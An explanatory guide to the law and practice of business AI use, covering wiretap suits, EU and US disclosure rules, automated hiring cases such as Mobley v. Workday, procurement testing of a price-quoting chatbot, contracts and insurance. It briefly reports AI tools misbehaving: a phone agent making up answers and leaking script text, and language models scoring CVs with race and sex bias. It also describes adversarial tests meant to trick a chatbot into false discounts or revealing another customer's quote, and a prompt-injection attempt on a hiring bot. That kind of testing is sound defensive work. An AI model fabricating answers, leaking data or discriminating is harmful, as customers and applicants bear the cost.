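Most of these suits target the vendor, but California's law also covers anyone who helps an eavesdropper, and plaintiffs sometimes sue the firm that uses the software. In Illinois, plaintiffs sued both the phone platform RingCentral and its customer Heartland Dental. A judge dismissed that case in January 2026, but Holland & Knight notes that it involved only federal law. California allows damages of $5,000 per violation, ten times the telephone law's basic amount, so 1,000 calls could produce the same $5 million exposure.

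Businesses hoped a new California law, SB 690, would end this kind of suit. An early version exempted anything done for a "commercial business purpose". The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 690* (2026) called this exemption "too blunt of a solution" because it could also protect genuine invasions of privacy. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026 stops private suits only over website trackers that log details such as addresses and routing, and it applies to many pending cases. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that people can still sue over recorded conversations.

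Until an appeals court chooses between the tests, a sales team's best protection is to say at the start of each call that an outside company's AI is listening, and to let people decline. Turning off the vendor's use of the data for training also helps, but under the capability test it may not be enough without the announcement.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires several kinds of disclosure. The duties started on August 2, 2026, including for systems already on the market. The only exception was that generative systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026).

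| Duty | Who has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | Provider | A refund assistant |
| Mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect | Provider | An image generator |
| Inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | Software that detects anger in callers' voices |
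| Label deepfakes | Deployer | A realistic video of a real athlete praising a shoe she never tried |
| Label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | An article about the safety of a medicine |

A marketing team that buys its tools will usually have only the deployer's duties. If the firm had its assistant built and runs it under its own brand, the firm may be the provider and have to ensure that the assistant tells people it is an AI. Ordinary product copy, such as a description of a sofa, needs no label because it is not on a matter of public interest. Text that is on a matter of public interest also needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

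Customer service teams are most likely to overlook the duty to disclose emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as the tone of someone's voice. The duty covers software that flags an angry caller by tone, but not software that looks only for angry words in a chat. Software that analyzes a caller's tone may also score the employee on the call. Telling staff about this would not make it legal, because the Act has banned inferring workers' emotions on the job since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons.

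The Act's definition of a deepfake leaves some cases unclear, because it covers realistic content that resembles *existing* people, objects, places or events. A generated video of a named hotel's pool would seem to qualify, but an invented guest beside an invented pool might not. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) notes that the European Commission adopted guidelines on July 20, 2026. A voluntary code of practice also has a section for deployers. DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act* says firms that sign the code may use it to show that they comply, once the Commission and the European AI Board have assessed it positively. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but Article 50 is only four months old, too new to have a record of enforcement. The EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as screening job applicants,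 to December 2027.

New York's law covers invented people, whom the EU's definition may miss. Since June 2026, advertisements there must conspicuously disclose any synthetic performer, meaning a generated figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The duty applies to whoever produces or creates the advertisement, if they actually know that the performer is synthetic. A firm may lack that knowledge if its agency doesn't tell it. The law exempts audio advertisements and the use of AI only to translate a real performer's words. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, which is small for a national brand.

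State chatbot laws apply under different conditions. Since 2019, California has prohibited firms from deceiving people into thinking a bot is human in order to sell them something. Maine requires firms that use a chatbot in trade to tell customers that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable consumer could otherwise be misled. Utah generally requires a business to disclose its use of AI only when a customer clearly asks, though it has stricter rules for licensed professions such as medicine. An assistant called "Emma" that never says it is software could therefore break the law in Maine from its first message, even if no customer has asked the question that would generally require disclosure in Utah.

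The future of such state laws is uncertain. JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards* reports that President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 meant to replace them with a national policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so firms still have to comply unless Congress or a court decides otherwise.

Many businesses argue that none of these special laws is necessary. A bot that pretends to be a person to make a sale is already deceptive, and so is a generated photograph that shows results nobody achieved. The Hamm court used only ordinary competition law to stop Aesthetify's chatbot from inventing qualifications, and the telephone law applied to AI voices without amendment. Each new statute also has its own definitions, and a small firm may have to pay a lawyer to find out whether the woman in its advertisement is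 a deepfake, a synthetic performer or neither.

This is a good argument about false claims, which the older law covers well, but a weaker one about hidden bots. Customers who never find out can't complain, and firms have a strong reason not to tell them. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, AI voice agents called more than 6,000 customers of a financial company to sell them loans. Purchases fell by almost 80% when the agent said at the start that it was a bot. Customers may be more used to AI now, but few sales managers would choose to disclose a bot if doing so lost them even a fraction of that many sales while their competitors stayed silent.

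Relying on old laws also causes problems. Californian courts have spent years deciding whether a software supplier can be a wiretapper, and Newsom wrote when signing SB 690 that the privacy act contains other "decades-old statutes that are also susceptible to abuse". A short rule requiring sales bots to say they are bots would be much easier for a marketing team to follow than the wiretap cases or three different state laws.

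## Automated decisions about applicants, workers and customers

The rules on advertising, sales calls and disclosure mostly concern what a firm tells people. Heavier duties apply when AI affects what the firm offers them, such as a job, a loan or a price. The same chatbot can be used for both. Someone can rewrite a clumsy job advertisement it drafts, but if it ranks 300 applicants and the recruiter interviews the top 20, the other 280 lose their chance at the job and will probably never learn why.

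### What counts as an automated decision

In an automated decision, a program's output determines, or helps determine, what happens to a person. Laws differ in how much of the decision the program must make for them to apply. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and are based "solely" on automated processing. California's privacy rules cover software that makes a significant decision without human involvement. Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, goes much further and applies when the output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome.

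Colorado's law covers a recruiter who always follows the software's ranking, because it lists ranking as one of the ways of influencing a decision. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out California's three-part test of human involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who simply invites the top 20 fails the second part. The GDPR probably covers the ranking too. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

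The firm can't tell from the results alone whether its recruiters are reviewing applications. A recruiter who reads every CV and agrees with the ranking 95% of the time produces much the same results as one who reads none. Recording which applications the recruiter opened and why she departed from the ranking would help.

A score that nobody reads can still affect a hiring decision if the software uses it to sort the list of applicants. A recruiter who reads from the top until she has enough candidates is relying on the score even if she never sees it. The firm should check whether the software sorts this way. If it doesn't, an unread score normally has no effect on the decision.

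A summary can do as much harm as a score. Suppose an AI assistant condenses a CV to five lines and leaves out that the applicant managed a team for ten years, and the recruiter rejects her. Colorado's law exempts tools used only to summarise information for human review, as long as they produce no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the outcome. The applicant could argue that choosing what to leave out is an inference, but she might never find out that a summary existed. Ordinary discrimination law has no such exemption, so the employer may be liable if the summaries leave out women's achievements more often than men's and fewer women get interviews as a result.

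### The iTutorGroup settlement

The first well-known American case about automated hiring involved a simple age limit. iTutorGroup hired people in the US to teach English online to students in China. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal discrimination law at work, said the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants this way in 2020. One of them noticed when she applied twice, changing only her date of birth, and got an interview only with the younger age. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

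A filter on dates of birth needs no AI, though people often call this the first AI discrimination settlement. The discrimination was unusually easy to prove because anyone who read the program could see the rule. A model that scores CVs may give older applicants lower scores without any rule about age, for example because it has learned to score recent graduates higher.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023. As Hale (2026) reports in *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, Mobley says the company's software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he sent his application, which suggests nobody had read it.

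Mobley alleges disparate impact by race, age and disability. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice excludes one group much more than another without good enough justification. He doesn't have to prove intent, which he would if he accused Workday of using a rule like iTutorGroup's. In November 2025 he asked to add three more named plaintiffs and claims of sex discrimination, and the judge allowed the late amendment.

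#### The vendor as the employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws mostly apply to employers, and Workday was not hiring Mobley. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency but let the case continue on the theory that it was an agent of the employers, since the laws define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Mobley alleged that employers had handed over to Workday the work of rejecting some applicants and recommending others, which they used to do themselves. Because the alleged agent was the company, the judge did not have to decide whether software can be an agent. A company that sells spreadsheet software would not be an agent merely because a recruiter used it to sort applicants.

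Lin went further on June 22, 2026, when she considered the claims under California's employment discrimination law. Workday argued that it could be liable only if its customers were. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she relied on a 2023 decision by the state's supreme court, under which an agent is directly liable for what it does on the employer's behalf. Because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters, the law can also protect applicants who live elsewhere.

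Lin also allowed an amended disability claim based on proxies, meaning details that stand in for a protected characteristic. The plaintiffs allege that hiring tools can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and mark people down for them. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a claim about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs lacked permission to add them.

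#### The collective and the latest motions

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim. People have to opt in to a collective action, unlike a class action, which usually includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out. The proposed collective covered people aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday's platform since September 24, 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations", according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*.

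Workday objected that its tools affect applicants differently at different employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that the judge found that the use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people was a common policy. She described the applicants' shared injury as losing the right to compete on equal terms, so differences in their qualifications did not matter at this stage. The bar for preliminary certification is low, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) note, and the court examines the question more closely once the parties have exchanged evidence.

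In 2026 Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law protects employees, but not job applicants, against disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have read the law this way, according to HR Dive, but Judge Lin disagreed. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports. A later appeal could still end the age claim, the one that more than 15,000 people have joined.

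The plaintiffs now want to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability as well. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's two filings, which concern three features: one compares a CV with a job posting, one measures how well an application matches the job, and one finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built the features, that they were trained on different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on. It also says there is no evidence that these features ever scored, sorted, ranked or screened most of the 15,000. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

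Workday also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or no reply, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and the nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features are fair. Most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing, with or without AI, so a tool could change who gets interviews without changing what most applicants experience. The plaintiffs' evidence also has a gap. Workday says their expert did not analyse age because the data they obtained contains no ages. No court has yet decided whether the tools disadvantage anyone.

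#### What the case means for employers

The plaintiffs are suing Workday on the theory that it acted as an agent of employers. That theory adds a defendant without excusing the employer, so an applicant can still sue the employer even if a vendor built the tool.

Employers should find out whether anyone has switched such features on. Workday's figures suggest that most of the employers in the dispute hadn't, but an HR team may have forgotten a setting that someone changed in 2022. Employers would also benefit from recording which features were active for each vacancy, which version was in use, and what happened to each applicant, because an employer that never used the AI may otherwise struggle to prove it.

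An employer can also compare how often the tool recommends each group. If it recommends 30% of applicants under 40 and 20% of those over 40, the older group's rate is two thirds of the younger group's. Under a rule of thumb that US regulators adopted in 1978 for race and sex, a ratio below four fifths is a warning sign. A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination, since the groups may differ in relevant experience, and with only a few dozen applicants the gap could be chance. But an employer that sees such a gap and does nothing will have a harder case to defend.

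Federal agencies are unlikely to bring these cases for now. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes. Applicants can still sue, and Lin certified the age collective three weeks after the order.

### Duties in the European Union

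The EU's AI Act classes AI for recruitment, promotion, dismissal and monitoring workers' performance as high-risk. It does the same for software that assesses whether individuals can repay a loan, though not for software that detects fraud. Article 26 sets out what deployers of these systems must do:

- follow the provider's instructions, and make sure that any data they control is relevant and representative
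- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- monitor the system, tell the provider about risks, and stop using it if it may be dangerous
- keep the logs under their control for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work, and tell applicants or customers that it plays a part in decisions about them.

Lenders that use AI to judge an individual's creditworthiness must also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they start using it. An HR officer can build a screening agent in a few minutes, but if that makes the firm a provider, it would also have to do the much longer work of managing risks, writing technical documentation and completing a formal assessment.

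None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for employment, credit and the other uses on the same list. It cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

The regulation also keeps an exemption for older systems. If a vendor first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, private employers that use it won't have the Article 26 duties, even if they buy it in 2029. Vendors update software often, so many tools may lose the exemption within a year or two. But the exemption gives vendors a reason to rush products out before the deadline and then avoid improving them.

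#### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, allows a firm to make a significant decision about a person by software alone only if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by law, or based on their explicit consent. Consent is a doubtful basis in hiring, because few applicants feel free to refuse. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

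The person can also ask how the decision was made. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough. A sales team that refuses contracts based on a purchased score therefore needs a vendor that can explain the score.

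### California and Colorado

Both states' rules start on January 1, 2027, but *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes that a legal challenge by xAI could delay Colorado's.

| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those with revenue over about $28 million, data on 100,000 consumers or households, or over half their revenue from selling or sharing data | Any size, including nonprofits |
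| Role of the software | Replaces human decision-making | Materially influences the decision |
| Before the decision | Detailed notice, including how to opt out | Short notice, which can be a prominent public one |
| After the decision | On request, how the software used the person's data | Explanation within 30 days if the outcome is bad for the person |
| Human alternative | An opt-out or an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision, with exceptions | Human review, as far as commercially reasonable |

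A firm can avoid California's rules by having a recruiter genuinely weigh each application. This won't work in Colorado if the ranking still affects who gets an interview. California also waives the opt-out requirement for a tool that only assesses whether applicants can do the job, as long as it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. An employer would have to test the tool to rely on this exception.

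Separate California employment regulations, in effect since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias.

Colorado's law is a weaker version of a 2024 state law that never took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* lists what the legislature dropped, including impact assessments, risk management programmes and a duty of reasonable care. An employer therefore has to explain a rejection but does not have to check in advance whether its tool is biased. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that residents can't sue and that many industries are exempt.

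Businesses object to the detail of Colorado's draft rules. The August draft presumes that an output influenced a decision if, for instance, it narrows the options or sets a threshold, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw argues that the October version still goes beyond the statute (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replies that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least twelve months to comply. His request for time is reasonable, since a firm can't design its notices properly until it has seen the final rules.

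### Credit and personalised prices

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long entitled rejected applicants to the specific main reasons for a lender's decision. A low score from a model does not qualify as a specific reason. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state's attorney general alleged that Earnest had not tested its AI underwriting model for disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Earnest denied wrongdoing.

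Pricing staff have fewer duties when their firm sells ordinary goods. Colorado's law covers the price of a loan or an insurance policy when that price could effectively shut someone out, but not a personalised price for a sofa. Since November 2025, New York has required the notice "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", with penalties of up to $1,000 per violation. EU consumer law also requires online sellers to disclose prices personalised by automated decisions. The two disclosure rules give customers a chance to shop elsewhere but don't limit how much more a firm may charge them.

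### Evidence on biased screening

Researchers can test a hiring model much as the iTutorGroup applicant tested its software, by changing only one detail. In a 2025 *PNAS Nexus* study, Jiafu An and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned names at random to signal race and sex. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and scored Black men lower. If an employer hired everyone above a certain score, these gaps would change a candidate's chances by about one to three percentage points.

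The models are now old, and a newer one may be biased by a different amount or in a different direction. The study also used general chatbots, so it is weak evidence about the features in the Workday case. It does show that a tool can favour one group and disadvantage another at the same time. An employer that compared only men with women would miss what happened to Black men.

Human recruiters are biased too, as defenders of AI screening point out. Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names, a gap of about the same size. The two studies measured different things, so they can't show whether people or models are fairer. But they suggest that employers shouldn't assume replacing recruiters with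 a model will make hiring either fair or much worse.

A model is easier to test for bias than a recruiter. An employer can run 1,000 pairs of CVs through it in an afternoon and repeat the test after every update, whereas a recruiter who knows about the test may behave differently. But a model's bias can also affect applicants at more companies. An applicant rejected by one prejudiced recruiter may do better at the next company, but one rejected by a biased model won't do better at a company that uses the same model with the same settings.

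Having a person make the final decision may not correct an AI system's bias. In a 2025 experiment, Kyra Wilson and colleagues asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations, with or without AI recommendations. The researchers made some of the recommendations favour a particular race. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one group, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

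The participants were not professional recruiters and had no real vacancy to fill, so experienced staff might resist the software more. Still, the result raises doubts about laws that rely mainly on a human reviewer for protection. A recruiter could pass all three parts of California's test and still reject the people the software had marked down. An employer could have recruiters record their own view of each application before they see the ranking. This takes longer, and some employers will object that they bought the tool to save that time.

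## Procurement review, contracts and insurance

Procurement review is the set of checks a firm makes on an AI tool before a department depends on it, when faults are cheapest to find. Many firms review expensive software this way, but only 38% of the breached organisations in IBM's 2026 study reported a strict approval process for AI, and the true share is probably lower.

### From request to approval

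The review starts when someone in the department fills in an intake form. A useful form fits on one page and covers what the tool will do, what data it will receive, who will rely on its output, and whether it can send, change or pay for anything without human involvement. It also covers who sells the tool and whose model it uses.

The form should name a business owner, someone in the department who is responsible for the tool after launch. The owner reads samples of its output, deals with complaints and can switch it off. The IT department can't do this job well because it doesn't know whether an answer about delivery charges is right.

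A reviewer then classifies the request by the worst harm the tool could plausibly do. Price is a poor guide to that harm. A free add-on that can send email from a salesperson's mailbox needs more checking than expensive photo-retouching software.

| Risk | Example | Checks before use |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rewriting public product descriptions in an approved business account | Confirm the account's settings, and have someone read the text before publication |
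| Medium | Summarising sales calls | Security, data terms, permissions and the law on recording |
| High | Quoting prices, ranking applicants, sending emails unprompted | All of the above, plus legal review, tests on the firm's own cases and a pilot |

The reviewer can refuse the tool, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as letting it save drafts but not send them. An approval should cover a stated purpose and lapse when the model, the data, the connectors or the purpose changes. The firm then repeats whichever checks the change affects. Otherwise, a tool the firm approved for taking notes can start emailing clients under the original approval.

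### A chatbot that quotes prices

Suppose a company sells made-to-measure blinds, and its marketing team wants to use a vendor's chatbot to quote prices on the website. The chatbot would cost $2,000 a month and give about 4,000 quotes. The reviewer puts it in the high-risk group because customers will rely on the prices and the firm may have to honour them.

The most important question is where the price comes from. The safer design passes the customer's measurements to ordinary software, which calculates the price from the firm's price list and displays it unchanged. The model can still misunderstand the measurements, but it can't make up a price. If the model reads the price list and writes the price itself, it can do both. The reviewer would also ask:

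- How soon does a change to the price list reach the chatbot?
- Who can edit the chatbot's instructions, and does anyone check the edits?
- Which company runs the model, and will the vendor give notice before changing it?
- What does the vendor keep about customers, and does anyone train on it?
- Can the firm read every conversation, and can it switch the chatbot off on a Sunday?

The team then writes 300 questions with known prices, worded the way customers write, with typos, mixed inches and centimetres, and two windows in one message. If the chatbot gets all 300 right, its error rate is probably below 1%, because a chatbot that was wrong 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of doing so (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An error rate of 1% would still mean 40 wrong prices a month. The calculation assumes that the test questions resemble real ones, so it is best to take them from old customer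 emails.

Next, the testers try to mislead the chatbot. They claim that someone in the showroom promised 40% off, mention a competitor's price, ask for a fabric the firm no longer sells, and ask to see another customer's quote. They change one price in the list and time how long the chatbot takes to use the new price. They also ask the vendor for the complete record of a conversation they choose.

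The firm should refuse the chatbot if the model writes the prices itself and the vendor can't change that, or if the vendor won't allow testing before the firm signs. It should also refuse if there are no usable logs or nobody in marketing will agree to own it. A failed test isn't always a reason to refuse. If the chatbot confuses inches with centimetres, for example, the vendor could make customers choose the unit from a menu, and the team could run the questions again.

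If the chatbot passes, the reviewer might approve a four-week pilot with a tenth of the website's visitors, on condition that the chatbot offers no discounts and tells customers that only the order confirmation fixes the price. The pilot would produce about 400 quotes, few enough for the owner, here the head of online sales, to check every one against the price list. After the full launch, she would check 50 a week, and the team would repeat the 300 questions every month and after every update it hears about.

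### What sales claims and certificates are worth

A vendor's demonstration is a poor substitute for such tests. In August 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, which sold small businesses an AI telephone agent, business coaching and licences to resell the agent. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief* (2025), Air AI advertised that the agent could "do the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. The FTC alleged that the agent often couldn't place calls, book appointments or record an email address.

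One buyer spent months on a test agent that would answer questions about a few floor plans for a building company. The agent read out parts of the script it was not supposed to say, hung up on people, and made up answers to questions he hadn't scripted. He decided he couldn't show it to the company. The pilot was sensible, but he had already bought a licence, and licences cost between $25,000 and $100,000.

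The FTC alleged that Air AI rarely honoured its refund guarantee, and quoted an August 2024 email in which one of the owners told buyers that the money had run out. The proposed settlement includes an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the defendants can't pay the full amount. They will pay $50,000, or about 26 cents for every $100 of the roughly $19 million that customers had paid. No court has ruled on the allegations. A buyer can guard against this kind of loss by testing first and then paying monthly, instead of relying on a refund guarantee.

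Certificates from outside auditors are better evidence than advertisements, though auditors can miss serious faults. About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by the vendor Paradox.ai. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, published on ian.sh, describes how the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got in on June 30, 2025. They found a login link for Paradox staff and typed "123456" as both username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. Each chat had a number, and by requesting a lower number than their own, they could open another applicant's chat and see that person's name and contact details.

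The fault was in the ordinary website software around the chatbot, Olivia. The researchers also tried prompt injection, but Olivia seemed to be limited to preset replies.

News reports often say that 64 million applicants were affected. The figure seems to come from the chat numbering, since the researchers' own test chat was roughly number 64,185,742. Paradox disputes that this many applicants were affected in its *Responsible Security Update* (2025). It says that most of the chat records contained no personal information, and that the researchers downloaded seven records, five of which contained some. It also says that nobody else had used the account since 2019. It is therefore uncertain how many people's details an attacker could have taken, but the number was probably far more than five.

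Paradox had announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits for ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security standards, according to Krebs on Security (2025). The company explained that it did not hold its contractors to its own security standards at the time. Its yearly penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, also missed the test account. Krebs on Security also found that malware had stolen passwords from a Paradox developer, including a seven-digit one he had used for the accounts of several large customers. Paradox said few of the stolen passwords still worked.

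How McDonald's had checked Paradox isn't public, but any checks it made didn't catch the test account. Communications of the ACM reports that McDonald's said afterwards that it holds vendors to high data protection standards. A buyer can ask for a list of every account that can open its data, including the vendor's own test accounts, with the date of each last login. With the vendor's permission, it can also log in as one restaurant and request another's records. Both checks are quick, and either could have exposed the problem. Even if both had failed, deleting old chats would have reduced the damage.

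### NIST and ISO on other companies' AI

A firm can base its review on existing frameworks. The US standards institute NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 followed that December. Both are voluntary and cover tools that a firm buys.

NIST's framework lists target outcomes under the headings govern, map, measure and manage. For third-party tools, it recommends policies on the risks of other companies' software and data, including infringing someone's rights. It also recommends a plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems and regular monitoring of the models inside these tools. The blinds company could turn each recommendation into a question on its form.

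ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system, meaning the responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which an organisation runs its AI. Its third-party controls require the organisation to divide responsibilities clearly between itself, its suppliers and its customers, and to have a process for making sure that what it buys fits its own approach to responsible AI.

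An outside auditor can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, but there is no NIST certificate. ISO certification is therefore more useful when assessing a vendor, while NIST's free framework is more useful to a small firm writing its own review. A buyer should check the scope of an ISO certificate, because it may cover only some of the vendor's products or offices. Even if the scope is right, the certificate covers how the vendor manages AI, and the vendor's chatbot could still misquote the price of blinds. Neither the ISO standard nor the NIST framework sets an acceptable error rate, so the firm has to decide whether 40 wrong prices a month is too many.

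### Contract terms

The contract determines what the firm can demand from the vendor after launch. Every useful term leaves something uncovered.

| Term | What to ask for | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Training on customer data | No training by the vendor or its model supplier | Data they have already used, and often data they have "anonymised" |
| Retention | Deletion after a fixed period and when the contract ends | Backups, and data a court orders the vendor to keep |
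| Subcontractors | A list, notice of changes and a right to object | The vendor may go ahead anyway and let the firm leave |
| New AI features | Notice, and features stay off until the firm turns them on | A new model inside an old feature, unless the term mentions it |
| Logs | Full conversations with the time and model version, which the firm can export | Errors in conversations that nobody reads |
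| Audit | Test reports, and a right to investigate after an incident | Faults outside the scope of the tests |
| Indemnity | The vendor pays for specified claims by outsiders | Claims of other kinds, and the firm's own losses |
| Liability cap | A high cap, and a higher one for data breaches | Everything above the cap |

The contract should also set a deadline for reporting incidents. Cloudflare first heard of the Salesloft Drift breach six days after the thief had copied its data.

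Buyers rarely get everything they ask for. The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, proposed an AI clause in March 2026 that barred vendors from training on government data and required incident reports within 72 hours, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) explains that the clause would also have overridden the vendor's standard terms. The revised proposal in June gave vendors more protection, including a cap on one kind of liability and a chance to fix faults before the government ends a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If the US government has to compromise, a company buying a $2,000-a-month chatbot will probably have to accept the vendor's terms or find another vendor.

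#### Indemnities and caps

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from particular events. AI vendors most often offer one for claims that their product infringes copyright, but a customer's complaint about a wrong price is a different kind of claim. Courts may hold a firm responsible for its chatbot's errors even if an outside developer set up the chatbot, as happened to Aesthetify. Without a suitable indemnity, the firm may have trouble passing on the cost.

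A liability cap limits what the vendor has to pay, however large the loss. Software contracts commonly set it at twelve months' fees, which for the blinds company is $24,000. Suppose a vendor update soon after launch drops the $200 fitting charge from every quote. The head of online sales has stopped checking her weekly sample, so nobody notices for three months. By then 1,500 customers have ordered, and the firm honours the prices at a cost of $300,000.

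| Cap | Most the vendor pays | Least the firm bears |
|---|---|---|
| Fees paid so far (three months) | $6,000 | $294,000 (98%) |
| Twelve months' fees | $24,000 | $276,000 (92%) |
| Three times the annual fees | $72,000 | $228,000 (76%) |
| A fixed $250,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 (17%) |

These are best cases for the firm. Many contracts also exclude lost profits or indirect losses, and the vendor might argue that the missing charges count as either. It could also point out that the firm chose to honour the quotes.

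Vendors have a fair argument for caps, because a vendor that earns $24,000 a year from a customer can't insure that customer's entire price list without charging much more. An unlimited promise from a small vendor may also be worth little, as Air AI's customers found with its refund guarantee. The blinds company would do better to find the error sooner. The missing charge cost it about $23,000 a week, so if the head of online sales had kept up her weekly check, the loss would probably have stayed below the twelve-month cap.

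### Insurance

Until recently, most business insurance policies didn't mention AI, and insurers covered or disputed AI losses under general wording. The industry calls this "silent AI" (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Many policies still don't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO, unrelated to the standards body), which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability insurance, which covers claims for injuries, damaged property and certain harms from advertising, such as defamation and copyright infringement. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the broadest exclusion removes all of this cover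 when the harm arises out of generative AI. Another removes cover only for advertising and similar personal harms, and the third removes cover for injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work.

A marketing team could easily lose cover under an exclusion for claims arising out of generative AI. The exclusion would apply if an AI-generated brochure copies a photographer's picture. It would probably also apply if a copywriter used a single sentence from a chatbot and that sentence defames a competitor. ISO's definition of generative AI covers any model that is trained on data and can "create content or responses", so it includes nearly every modern chatbot. Some insurers write their own definitions, and Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* predicts lawsuits over them, for example about whether a plain chatbot is an "autonomous agent".

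It isn't clear how many firms these exclusions affect. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace found 4,078 records of such exclusions in insurers' filings with state regulators up to July 31, 2,369 of them in force. No one has counted the customers' policies that contain them, although a later article by Rosanes is headlined *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (2026). Chubb, Travelers and AIG were among the insurers that had filed by April. In July a vice president at ISO's parent company, who had helped write the exclusions, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

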